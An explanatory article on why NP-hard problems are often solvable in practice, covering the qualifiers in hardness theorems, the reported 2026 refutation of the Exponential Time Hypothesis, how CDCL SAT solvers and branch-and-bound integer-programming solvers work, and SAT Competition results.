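# Worst-case intractability and the structure of real-world problem instances

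## What NP-hardness says and what it leaves open

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found a method that quickly solves all cases of any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe that none exists. Many practical problems are NP-hard, including exam timetabling, delivery routing and chip layout. Yet engineers routinely solve enormous cases of these problems by computer, so a problem can be NP-hard even if many of its large cases can be solved in practice.

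### Problems, instances and running time

A *problem* is a general question with blanks in it, and an *instance* is the question with the blanks filled in. The travelling salesman problem is to decide whether a given set of places can be visited in a round trip no longer than a given budget. One instance consists of 24,978 places in Sweden, the distances between them and a budget of 855,597 units; Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts its history. The other standard example is *SAT*, short for satisfiability. A SAT instance is a Boolean formula, usually a list of *clauses*, each of which joins a few *literals* (a variable or its negation) with "or". The problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes the variables as on/off switches and the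 clauses as rules. One rule might require at least one of the following: switch 1 on, switch 2 off or switch 3 on. When no clause has more than three literals, the problem is called 3-SAT.

The *size* of an instance is the length of its description, though for formulas people often use the number of variables, n. Theorists judge an algorithm by how its *worst-case* running time, the longest it takes on any instance of a given size, grows with size. Polynomial time stays below some fixed power of the size, such as n³, while exponential time grows like 2ⁿ. A formula with 100 true/false variables has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible settings, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need some forty trillion years to try them all. Faster hardware hardly helps an exponential method. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can handle instances ten times as large with an n³ method,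 but only about ten more variables with a 2ⁿ method.

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. (The N stands for "nondeterministic", not "non".) For the travelling salesman problem, the certificate is the tour itself, which an algorithm checks by adding up the distances and comparing the total with the limit. Nobody knows a comparable certificate for a no, since failing to find a shorter tour does not show that none exists. Every problem in P is also in NP, and sometimes a problem known to be in NP turns out to be in P as well. Theorists had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it is also in P (MIT Technology Review, *The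 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science*, 2021).

Reductions connect the hard problems of NP. A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast method for B yields a fast method for A. Suppose a university wants to fit its exams into four time slots so that no student has two at once. A reduction to SAT gives each exam two Boolean variables, whose four combinations stand for the four slots. For every pair of exams with a student in common, it adds four clauses, one per slot, each forbidding the pair from sharing that slot. The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when a workable timetable exists. The translation uses only two variables per exam and four clauses per clash, so it runs in polynomial time and shows that SAT is at least as hard as four-slot timetabling.

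Stephen Cook showed in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently in 1973, that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. This works because a formula can describe, step by step, the run of the program that checks a certificate. A problem to which everything in NP reduces is *NP-hard*, and if it is also in NP, it is *NP-complete*. To prove a new problem NP-hard, a researcher reduces SAT, or another problem already known to be NP-hard, to it. Researchers have proved thousands of problems NP-hard this way, including 3-SAT, four-slot timetabling and the travelling salesman problem with a budget. Finding the shortest tour is also NP-hard, but it is not in NP because NP contains only yes-or-no problems.

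### The qualifiers in the theorem

An NP-hardness theorem for a problem X means that, if P differs from NP, no algorithm solves every instance of X exactly in time polynomial in the instance's size. Almost every phrase in that statement limits what the theorem rules out.

The "if" is there because nobody has proved that P differs from NP. The question is one of the seven in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*, and it was still open in early December 2026. A related conjecture, Leslie Valiant's VP ≠ VNP from 1979, may have been proved. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released one later the same day. Valiant conjectured that no circuit of additions and multiplications with only polynomially many gates can compute the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum that defines the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Theorists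 have regarded the conjecture as a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Proof-checking software accepted Anthropic's proof, but no human mathematician had checked it, according to the company's own notes, which are reproduced in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Aaronson now has the feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. In late November, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, also reported rumours that the laboratories are holding back results. A proof of P ≠ NP would remove only the "if" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

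If P differs from NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for SAT fails on infinitely many formulas, since a programmer could repair a finite list of failures by storing the answers. This doesn't imply anything about how common those formulas are, or whether a chip designer will ever write one down. (How hard instances are when they come from a stated random source, *average-case hardness*, is a separate question with separate assumptions.) In a comment on his blog post *SAT Solvers*, Lipton (2009) imagines a person who keeps receiving graphs to colour with four colours, so that no two linked points match, and who always succeeds, although the problem is NP-hard. The explanation might be that all the graphs were planar, meaning that someone could draw them on paper without crossing lines, since every planar graph has such a colouring. If nobody had yet thought of planarity, the run of successes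 would wrongly seem to contradict the problem's NP-hardness.

Requiring an exact solution can add a great deal of work, as the Swedish tour shows. Keld Helsgaun found his route of 855,597 units on 18 March 2003. By June the researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, so his route was at most 69 units longer than the optimum, less than a hundredth of one per cent. Closing that gap took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer, and it left the route unchanged. A haulier would have been content with the route in March 2003. For points in the plane, such near-optimal tours can be found efficiently: for any percentage fixed in advance, a polynomial-time algorithm returns a tour within that percentage of the shortest. This is not true of every problem, unless P = NP. In Max-3SAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible,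 even getting within a certain constant factor of the best is NP-hard.

"Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how running time grows as instances get larger without limit, but they don't determine how long an algorithm takes at any particular size. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but needs more than 10³⁰ steps at n = 2, while one that takes 1.001ⁿ steps is exponential but needs only about 22,000 at n = 10,000. An NP-hardness theorem therefore sets no minimum time for an instance with fifty cities, or with fifty thousand.

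Finally, the theorem is about a single algorithm that must handle every instance. A programmer who needs to solve only instances of a certain kind may find a fast method for that kind, and another programmer may find a different method for another kind. The theorem still applies to a combination of these methods, because the combination is itself a single algorithm, so it must fail on some instances. But a programmer with a specific job doesn't need it to handle every instance.

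One such kind is 2-SAT, in which each clause has only two literals. A clause "a or b" amounts to two implications: if a is false then b is true, and if b is false then a is true. The formula has no satisfying setting exactly when, for some variable, chains of these implications lead from the variable being true to it being false and back again. An algorithm can check for this in time proportional to the length of the formula, so 2-SAT is in P. Allowing a third literal per clause makes the problem NP-complete.

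This gives a simple way to build a huge instance that is easy to solve. For example, an instance could have a million variables, a first clause that requires x₁ to be true, and a clause "xᵢ is false or xᵢ₊₁ is true" for each consecutive pair. The variables have 2 to the power of a million possible settings, a number with 301,030 digits. But x₁ forces x₂ to be true, which forces x₃, and so on, so a laptop can find the only solution in 999,999 such steps, which take well under a second. Adding a clause that requires the last variable to be false makes the instance unsolvable, and the same steps prove it. Counting solutions is also easy. Without its first clause, the original chain has exactly 1,000,001 solutions, because once one variable is true, all later ones must be true.

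The number of variables is thus a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the algorithm. Dias and Lima proved that one elaborate general algorithm for counting solutions needs time exponential in the cube root of n on simple chains of this sort, whose solutions are easy to count by hand.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers dispute how hard the worst case is. P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems. It would still allow an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2 to the power √n steps. For 10,000 variables, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for trying every assignment. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Loosely, the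 hardest instances always require exhaustive search over some fixed fraction of the variables. Hundreds of results about other problems depend on ETH.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted it. OpenAI's algorithm decides 3-SAT, and even counts the solutions, in a time whose main factor is

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))),

where the O hides a constant multiplier. Since √(log n) eventually outgrows log log n, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, and no fixed c survives. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis is "toast". OpenAI supplied a machine-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound, and two researchers soon posted simpler arguments. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a long-standing sceptic of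 the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review.

Dias and Lima illustrate the idea behind one version of the algorithm with a small example. If 100 switches fell into two teams of 50 and no rule mixed the teams, one could count the valid settings of each team and multiply the counts, which would take 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas do not split like that, so the algorithm alters them until they do. The example has three switches and the rules "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both, but the rules share switch 2. The algorithm replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, where T can be varied. Each rule scores 1 if the setting obeys it and 0 if not, and the product of the scores, summed over all settings, is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule no longer mentions switch 2, so the formula splits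 and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. From that value and the line's slope, −2, one can work back to the total at T = 0, which is the true count, 5. In a large formula the line becomes a curve of high degree, and the difficulty is keeping the number of T values and slopes small.

None of this makes any actual formula easier to solve. OpenAI gave no value for the hidden constant. Dias and Lima calculate that if it were 3, the general bound would beat trying every setting only for formulas with more than about 10¹²⁶ variables. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. They also traced the constants through the proof of the sharpest bound and found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the guarantee starts to help only when the formula's size is a number with more than a billion binary digits. Nobody could write such a formula down. The algorithm might do better than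 its proof guarantees, but that is only a hope. Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody outside his field would feel any immediate consequences (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard).

Most of the lower bounds that relied on ETH still hold, with a slightly smaller exponent, under a weaker conjecture. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) turn to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3-SAT, it amounts to the claim that no algorithm runs in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are compatible with this claim because their exponent, although a shrinking fraction of n, eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε. For the travelling salesman problem in the plane, ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of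 n^(1/2−ε).

The episode also shows that a faster algorithm for one NP-complete problem need not speed up the others. A reduction may enlarge the instance, and although any polynomial enlargement is harmless to the question of P versus NP, even a small one can cancel a small speed-up. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the details for several graph problems. Vertex cover, which asks for a few points that touch every link of a network, would inherit the speed-up. Problems that also require the chosen points to be connected apparently would not, because the natural way to express connectedness in a formula takes on the order of n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the saving. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, and the best known method for the general problem still takes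 about 2ⁿ steps.

### Planning and games

Some problems seem to lie beyond NP. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains all of NP. General planning is the problem of deciding whether any sequence of actions leads from a starting state to a goal, given each action's preconditions and effects. It is PSPACE-hard. Even the shortest plan may be exponentially long, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a plan can be too long to serve as a certificate. In a game, a winning strategy has to contain an answer to every reply by the opponent. Hex on an n × n board is PSPACE-complete. Chess on an n × n board, with no limit on the length of play, is harder still, and theorists have proved, without assuming that P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time algorithm decides every position. That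 theorem still concerns only perfect play on arbitrarily large boards. It implies nothing about ordinary chess, which has a board of one size, and a program can beat every human being without playing perfectly. Engineers who verify circuits often avoid a PSPACE problem by asking whether the circuit can reach a bad state within K steps, instead of whether it can ever reach one. For moderate K, that is a SAT instance. Beame considered this a great advantage, since SAT is "only" NP-complete.

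His remark belongs to an old disagreement. Lipton wrote in 2009 that theorists are sure SAT is hard, while the people who build solvers are sure they can handle most instances from real applications. Both can be right, because the theorem has so many qualifiers. It is still unclear whether hardness theorems constrain the instances that people and machines actually meet and, where they do not, who gains from it. Some writers already infer from these theorems a limit on superhuman AI. They argue that a smarter agent would run into the same intractable problems as everyone else, and so would get little advantage from being smarter.

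## How SAT solvers work and what they can solve

Most modern SAT solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL. A CDCL solver guesses values for the variables until some clause becomes false, works out which guesses caused the failure, and adds a clause that excludes that combination from the rest of the search. CDCL grew out of DPLL, which Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland developed in the early 1960s.

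### Backtracking without learning

DPLL is a backtracking search. The solver makes a *decision* by giving a variable a value, then works out what follows. If all but one of a clause's literals are false and the last has no value yet, that literal must be true. *Unit propagation* applies this rule until nothing more follows. This alone solves the million-variable chain from the previous section.

A *conflict* occurs when a decision and its consequences make every literal of some clause false. DPLL then returns to the latest decision for which it has tried only one value, and tries the other. If no such decision remains, it has covered every possibility and the formula is unsatisfiable. Propagation lets the search skip huge numbers of assignments, but DPLL keeps no record of why a branch failed, so it can reach the same contradiction many times.

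### One conflict, step by step

Four clauses are enough to show what CDCL does differently:

1. not-x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃
2. not-x₁ or not-x₂ or x₄
3. not-x₃ or not-x₄
4. x₅ or x₆

Suppose the solver first decides that x₁ is true. Clauses 1 and 2 each still have two open literals, so nothing follows. It then decides that x₅ is true, which satisfies clause 4. Third, it decides that x₂ is true. Now clause 1 forces x₃ to be true and clause 2 forces x₄ to be true, but clause 3 does not allow both to be true.

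DPLL would simply switch x₂ to false. CDCL first analyses the conflict, using the *resolution* rule. Resolution combines a clause containing x with a clause containing not-x into a single clause made of all their other literals. If "A or x" and "B or not-x" both hold, then "A or B" must hold as well, since x can rescue only one of the two. The analysis starts from the violated clause and works backwards through the clauses that forced its literals:

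- Clause 3 is "not-x₃ or not-x₄". Clause 2 forced x₄, so the solver resolves clauses 2 and 3 on x₄ and gets "not-x₁ or not-x₂ or not-x₃".
- Clause 1 forced x₃. Resolving the new clause with clause 1 on x₃ gives "not-x₁ or not-x₂".

The solver stops as soon as the clause has only one literal whose value dates from the latest decision. Here that literal is not-x₂. The solver then adds "not-x₁ or not-x₂" to the formula as a *learned clause*. This rules out no solutions, because the clause follows from the original ones. The learned clause does not mention x₅, because the decision about x₅ played no part in the conflict.

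The solver then *backjumps* to x₁, the latest earlier decision that the learned clause mentions, and cancels everything it decided afterwards, including x₅. With x₁ still true, the learned clause has one open literal left, so unit propagation sets x₂ to false. That satisfies clauses 1 and 2. The solver can finish by deciding that x₅ and x₃ are true, and clause 3 then forces x₄ to be false.

On this formula DPLL does just as well, because switching x₂ to false happens to lead straight to a solution. Learning helps when an early guess was wrong. Suppose the formula also contains "not-x₁ or x₂ or x₇", "not-x₁ or x₂ or x₈" and "not-x₇ or not-x₈". Then x₂ can be neither true nor false while x₁ is true, so x₁ must be false. Suppose too that x₅ and x₆ are replaced by thirty pairs of variables, with clauses requiring the two members of each pair to differ, and that the solver decides all thirty pairs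 after x₁ and before x₂. DPLL fails with x₂ true, fails with x₂ false, goes back to the thirtieth pair, swaps its values, and reaches the same two conflicts again. It tries all 2³⁰ settings of the pairs, reaching more than two billion conflicts, before it changes x₁.

CDCL needs two conflicts. After the first it learns "not-x₁ or not-x₂", jumps back over all thirty pairs and sets x₂ to false. This forces x₇ and x₈ to be true, which produces the second conflict, and the analysis of that one yields the clause "not-x₁". (The count for DPLL ignores one of its shortcuts, which settles a variable at once if it appears with only one sign. That would save DPLL here, but in a large formula most variables appear with both signs.)

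### The rest of the solver

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah combined conflict analysis, learning and backjumping in a solver called GRASP, published in 1996. Chaff followed in 2001, and its designers paid close attention to what takes time on real computers. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) treats these two solvers as the basis of the breakthrough in practical SAT solving around 2000.

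Solvers spend most of their running time on unit propagation, and Chaff made it much faster. A naive solver checks every clause that contains a variable each time the variable gets a value. Chaff *watches* two literals in each clause. While neither is false, the clause cannot force a value or cause a conflict, so the solver can ignore it. When a watched literal becomes false, the solver looks for another literal in the clause that isn't false to watch in its place. The clause can force a value or cause a conflict only if there is none. Backtracking takes no extra work because the solver can keep watching the same literals.

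Chaff also introduced a fast way to choose the next decision. Every variable has an *activity* score. After each conflict the solver raises the scores of the variables involved, and older contributions gradually fade. The solver then picks the unassigned variable with the highest score. In the worked example, the scores of x₁ to x₄ would rise and those of x₅ and x₆ would not, so the search would focus on variables involved in recent conflicts. Many solvers also store the last value each variable had and try that value first.

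From time to time the solver *restarts*, cancelling all its decisions but keeping the learned clauses and the scores. The scores have changed since the search began, so the new attempt starts with different variables. This limits the damage from a bad early decision. Frequent restarts tend to help with unsatisfiable formulas, and longer uninterrupted runs with satisfiable ones. Since there is no way to tell in advance whether a formula is satisfiable, recent solvers alternate between the two.

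Learned clauses take up memory and slow down propagation, so the solver has to delete most of them. Glucose, a solver that won competitions in the early 2010s, popularized a simple test for which ones to keep. The test counts the different decisions that gave a clause's literals their values, either directly or through propagation. A clause with a low count needs few further decisions before it forces a variable's value. The solver may later have to relearn a clause it deleted.

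Solvers also do a good deal of work before the search starts. In *variable elimination*, the solver replaces all clauses that contain x or not-x with every clause that resolution on x can derive from them. It usually does this only when the formula doesn't grow much. In the worked example, eliminating x₄ turns clauses 2 and 3 into "not-x₁ or not-x₂ or not-x₃", and eliminating x₃ then leaves "not-x₁ or not-x₂". This preprocessing would have found the learned clause without any decisions. Most current solvers also repeat such simplifications during the search, a technique called *inprocessing*.

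Another kind of preprocessing exploits symmetry. If a university can fit its exams into four interchangeable time slots, relabelling the slots gives other workable timetables, up to 24 in all. A solver trying to prove that no timetable exists may have to refute each relabelled version of the same failed attempt separately. A clause placing the first exam in the first slot removes many of these versions. It never makes a solvable problem unsolvable, because any workable timetable has a relabelled version that satisfies the clause. In *Satsuma*, Anders, Brenner and Rattan (2026) describe a program that finds such symmetries in a plain list of clauses and adds clauses to break them. They found that it speeds up Kissat, a leading CDCL solver, on inputs from the SAT Competition.

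In *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*, Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) run Satsuma before Kissat's simplifications, because variable elimination can hide the symmetries that Satsuma looks for. Their system searches the original formula while the preprocessing runs, then gradually moves its processors to the simplified version.

### How strong clause learning is

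A *resolution proof* that a formula is unsatisfiable is a list of clauses ending in the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. Each clause is either in the formula or follows from two earlier ones by resolution. Whenever a CDCL solver answers "unsatisfiable", such a proof can be built from its learned clauses, so a log of the run can serve as a certificate of unsatisfiability. The log may be exponentially long, however, whereas NP requires a short certificate for a yes answer.

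DPLL runs also correspond to resolution proofs, but only to *tree-like* ones, which must derive a clause again each time they use it. For some formulas, the shortest tree-like proof is exponentially longer than the shortest proof that can reuse clauses. The two billion conflicts in the example above are a small instance of this repeated work.

As Atserias, Fichte and Thurley (2011) explain, the proof system behind modern solvers is always a subsystem of resolution. So if every resolution proof for a formula is enormous, no choice of decisions, restarts or deletions will let the basic CDCL search refute it quickly. Such formulas exist, and some are quite small. Symmetry breaking can let solvers refute some of them quickly by adding clauses that resolution could derive from the original formula only through an enormous proof.

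CDCL can also make use of every short resolution proof, though this is less obvious. Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal gave the first result of this kind, for clause learning with unlimited restarts, but their version of the solver sometimes had to ignore a contradiction it had already reached, which no real solver does. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche removed this requirement in *On the Power of Clause-Learning SAT Solvers with Restarts* (2009). They considered solvers that learn *asserting* clauses, which force a new value straight after the backjump, as "not-x₁ or not-x₂" does in the example. If a formula has a resolution proof, some run of such a solver refutes the formula in a number of steps polynomial in the proof's length. Nobody has determined exactly how much of this strength depends on restarts.

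That theorem applies only to some run of the solver, one in which it always branches on the right variable, restarts at the right moment and keeps every clause it will need, as if it already had the proof. This is a strong assumption. With ideal choices on a satisfiable formula, a solver would guess the correct value of every variable at the first attempt, so every satisfiable instance would be easy.

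Real solvers choose which variable to branch on by activity scores and similar rules, which can make them very slow on some formulas. In 2020 Marc Vinyals constructed formulas that have short resolution proofs but on which CDCL takes exponential time with several common branching rules. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find a resolution proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Under the same assumption, no branching rule can make CDCL fast on every formula that has a short proof.

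Atserias and colleagues proved a guarantee that does not assume ideal choices, for a solver that makes its decisions at random and restarts often. If a formula with n variables has a resolution proof in which no clause has more than k literals, this solver will very probably refute it within about n^(2k+2) conflicts and restarts. That bound is polynomial for a fixed k, but with a thousand variables and k = 3 it is 10²⁴, far more than any computer could carry out, and practical solvers handle much larger formulas in minutes. The theorem shows that clause learning can find such narrow proofs even when decisions are random, but it does not explain the speed that engineers observe.

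### What solvers achieve

One early success was bounded model checking, which checks whether a circuit can reach a bad state within K steps. Around the year 2000, the resulting formulas had tens of thousands of variables and clauses, and CDCL solved some of them up to a hundred times faster than any other approach. Solvers now routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. They check software as well as hardware, and find compatible versions of software packages.

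Mathematicians also use SAT solvers. One problem was whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to show that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. They split the formula encoding the problem into up to a million parts and needed about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes. Yet the formula has fewer than 8,000 variables, which is tiny by industrial standards.

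The yearly SAT Competition gives a more systematic picture. In the main track each solver runs on one processor core and has 5,000 seconds per formula. It must also supply a certificate: a satisfying assignment for a yes, or a proof that a separate program can check for a no. (AI-written and AI-tuned solvers compete for prizes of their own.)

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the main track solved 327 of the 400 formulas, leaving about 18 per cent unsolved. The best solver in the parallel track, which had many cores but only 1,000 seconds, solved 337. The main-track winner also solved the most satisfiable formulas, 173, but CaDiCaL solved the most unsatisfiable ones, 161 to the winner's 154. Some formulas were so large that solvers ran out of memory while reading them.

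In 2026 the winner of the main track, a combination of Satsuma and Kissat, solved 276 formulas, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from the Karlsruhe research group behind Mallob. The organisers choose a new set of formulas each year, so a lower count than in earlier years doesn't mean that solvers got worse. The share solved could be anywhere from under half to about nine-tenths, because the rules, in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, announced only that there would be between 300 and 600 formulas.

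These percentages are also a poor estimate of how often a solver fails in ordinary use. The organisers look for challenging new formulas, and each team that enters a solver has to submit some of its own. A formula that every solver finishes in a second can't help rank them, though an engineer may meet thousands of those for every hard one. The competition mostly measures progress on formulas near the limit of what solvers can handle.

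### Better algorithms or faster computers

Computers became much faster over the same decades, so some of the progress might have come from hardware. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) describes an experiment to separate the effects of better hardware and better algorithms. It compared solvers about twenty years old running on new computers with modern solvers running on computers about twenty years old. The results showed that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware. Fichte and colleagues later made the stronger claim that algorithmic progress "dominates".

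In *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) compared winning and historically important solvers from three decades on the same hardware. They patched the solvers to run on current machines and gave each one 5,000 seconds per formula. The table shows how many formulas six of the solvers solved.

| Solver | 300 formulas from the 2011 competition | 400 formulas from the 2022 competition |
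|---|---|---|
| Boehm (1992, DPLL) | 19 | 14 |
| GRASP (1997) | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 |
| MiniSat (2005) | 153 | 135 |
| Glucose (2012) | 213 | 201 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 245 | 284 |

Kissat-MAB solved six times as many of the 2022 formulas as Chaff and forty times as many as GRASP. The GRASP and Chaff failures were all timeouts, not crashes caused by old code. But the size of the gap depends on the formulas. Chaff solved a third of the 2011 set but only an eighth of the 2022 set. People who submit formulas today presumably try them on today's solvers, which may make old solvers look worse than they were on the problems of their own time.

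GRASP, which learned clauses, also did worse on the 2022 set than a 1992 DPLL solver without clause learning. Clause learning seems to have required Chaff's fast propagation, and branching that took little computation, to work well on formulas of this size.

Biere and colleagues compiled the data to answer a claim that SAT solving had seen "no major performance breakthrough" in close to two decades. They attribute the claim to Sakallah and Marques-Silva, the inventors of GRASP. The data partly support it. No single later solver multiplied the number of solved formulas as Chaff did, but the total on the 2022 set has more than doubled since MiniSat through many smaller improvements. Progress has also been uneven. After twenty years, the best solvers in the comparison still solved only 80 of the 100 formulas from the 2002 competition.

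The 2026 results suggest that much more computing power can yield only a few more solved formulas. In the cloud track, Mallob had 800 cores for 200 seconds per formula, 32 times the processor time allowed in the main track. It solved 301 formulas, 25 more than the sequential winner. In the parallel track, it had 32 cores for 1,000 seconds per formula, a fifth of its processor time in the cloud track, and solved 300. The machines and programs differed, so this isn't a controlled experiment. The extra cores did produce answers much sooner, which can matter a great deal to an engineer waiting for them.

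### Planning as satisfiability

A SAT solver can also find plans, although general planning is PSPACE-hard. In 1992, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed doing this by fixing the number of steps, K, in advance. Suppose a truck and a parcel are at a depot, and the parcel has to get to a shop. The possible actions are to load the parcel, drive to the shop and unload. The translation into SAT creates one variable for each fact at each moment, such as "the parcel is in the truck after step 1", and one for each action at each step, such as "the truck drives at step 2".

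Some clauses fix the starting state and the goal. Others state what each action requires and brings about. For example, if the truck drives from the depot to the shop at step 2, it must be at the depot after step 1 and at the shop after step 2. A third group prevents facts from changing unless an action changes them, so if the parcel is in the truck after step 2 but was not there after step 1, someone must have loaded it at step 2. A fourth group prevents incompatible actions from happening at the same step, such as loading the parcel and driving the truck away.

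The planner tries K = 1, then K = 2, and so on. With one or two steps, the truck formula is unsatisfiable. With three, it has a solution, and the true action variables give the plan: load, drive, unload. The two failures prove that no shorter plan exists. These formulas grow quickly. A problem with 1,000 facts, 5,000 possible actions and 50 steps needs about 300,000 variables, but this is well within the usual range of modern solvers. SATPLAN, a planner built on this idea, took first place for optimal planning at the International Planning Competition in 2004 and shared it in 2006.

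In the 1990s, planners often used *local search* instead of DPLL. A local search solver gives every variable a random value, then flips one variable at a time to reduce the number of false clauses. This can find a plan quickly, but it cannot show that no plan exists, so it cannot prove that a plan is the shortest. Modern solvers often combine the two approaches. Mallob, for instance, runs a few local search threads alongside its CDCL solvers.

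Fixing K works well when plans are reasonably short. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, so the formula would need more than a million copies of every fact and action. Showing that there is no plan with 50 steps also doesn't rule out one with 51. Circuit verification has the same problem, since a circuit that is safe for 50 steps might fail at the next. A method called IC3 often avoids this problem. It uses a SAT solver to solve many small problems, most of them about a single step of the circuit, and builds up a description of a set of states from the results. The set must contain the starting state and no bad states, and the circuit must never be able to leave it. If IC3 finds such a set, the circuit is safe for any number of steps.

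## How integer-programming solvers work and how close they come to the optimum

A SAT solver answers yes-or-no questions, but many practical problems require finding the cheapest or most profitable choice. Engineers usually write these as *integer programs*, which maximise or minimise a linear function under linear constraints, with some or all variables restricted to whole numbers. If only some are restricted, the program is usually called a MILP (mixed-integer linear program). A variable that can only be 0 or 1 represents a yes-or-no choice. According to *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012), the UK's National Coal Board used an early commercial program of this kind in the 1960s to select mines for closure.

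Integer programming is NP-hard because SAT is a special case of it. The clause "x or not-y or z" becomes x + (1 − y) + z ≥ 1, with every variable either 0 or 1.

### A small example

Suppose a company has £14 million to spend on four projects, a, b, c and d. They cost £5, £7, £4 and £3 million and would earn £8, £11, £6 and £4 million. The company can't carry out part of a project. Its problem is to

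maximise 8a + 11b + 6c + 4d

subject to 5a + 7b + 4c + 3d ≤ 14, where each variable is 0 or 1.

There are only 16 combinations here, but each further project doubles the number. A solver starts with the *linear relaxation*, which is the same problem without the whole-number requirement, so each variable can take any value from 0 to 1. With a single constraint, the relaxation is easy to solve by hand, by choosing projects in order of earnings per pound, which here is a, b, c, d. Projects a and b together cost 12, which leaves enough for half of c, so the total earned is 8 + 11 + 3 = 22. The company can't do half a project, but every choice it can make is also allowed in the relaxation, so none can earn more than 22.

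The solver then *branches* on c, the fractional variable. If c is 0, the relaxation's best solution is a, b and two-thirds of d, worth about 21.67. If c is 1, it is a, c and five-sevenths of b, worth about 21.86. All the earnings are whole numbers, so no choice of whole projects in either branch can be worth more than 21. Projects b, c and d cost exactly 14 and earn 21. If the solver already has that solution, it can stop after three relaxations. Otherwise, it keeps splitting the branch where c is 1, first on b and then on a, and finds the solution there. This method, called *branch and bound*, covers every possibility, as CDCL does, but it discards a branch when its bound is no better than the best solution found so far.

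A solver therefore keeps two numbers throughout the search, the value of the best solution found and the best proven bound on the optimum. Rounding c down to 0 in the first relaxation gives projects a and b, worth 19, so at that point the optimum must lie between 19 and 22. The difference between the two numbers is the *optimality gap*. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) describes knowing this gap as an advantage over methods that only search for good solutions, because a user who stops the solver early still knows how much better any other solution could be.

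*Cutting planes* reduce the gap without branching. Projects a, b and c together cost 16, so the company can afford at most two of them:

a + b + c ≤ 2.

This constraint excludes the relaxation's solution, in which the three variables add up to 2.5, without excluding any set of whole projects the company can afford. The relaxation's best value falls to about 21.67, at a = b = 1 and d = ⅔, which proves that 21 is the most the company can earn. Projects a, b and d together cost 15, which gives a second cut, a + b + d ≤ 2. With both cuts, the relaxation's best solution is b = c = d = 1. This solution has no fractions, so it is the optimum, and the solver doesn't have to branch.

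Larger problems may need exponentially many cuts, so solvers add the ones that seem most useful and then branch, a combination called *branch and cut*. Most solvers choose the next branching variable based on how much branching on each variable has improved the bound before, much as CDCL solvers use activity scores.

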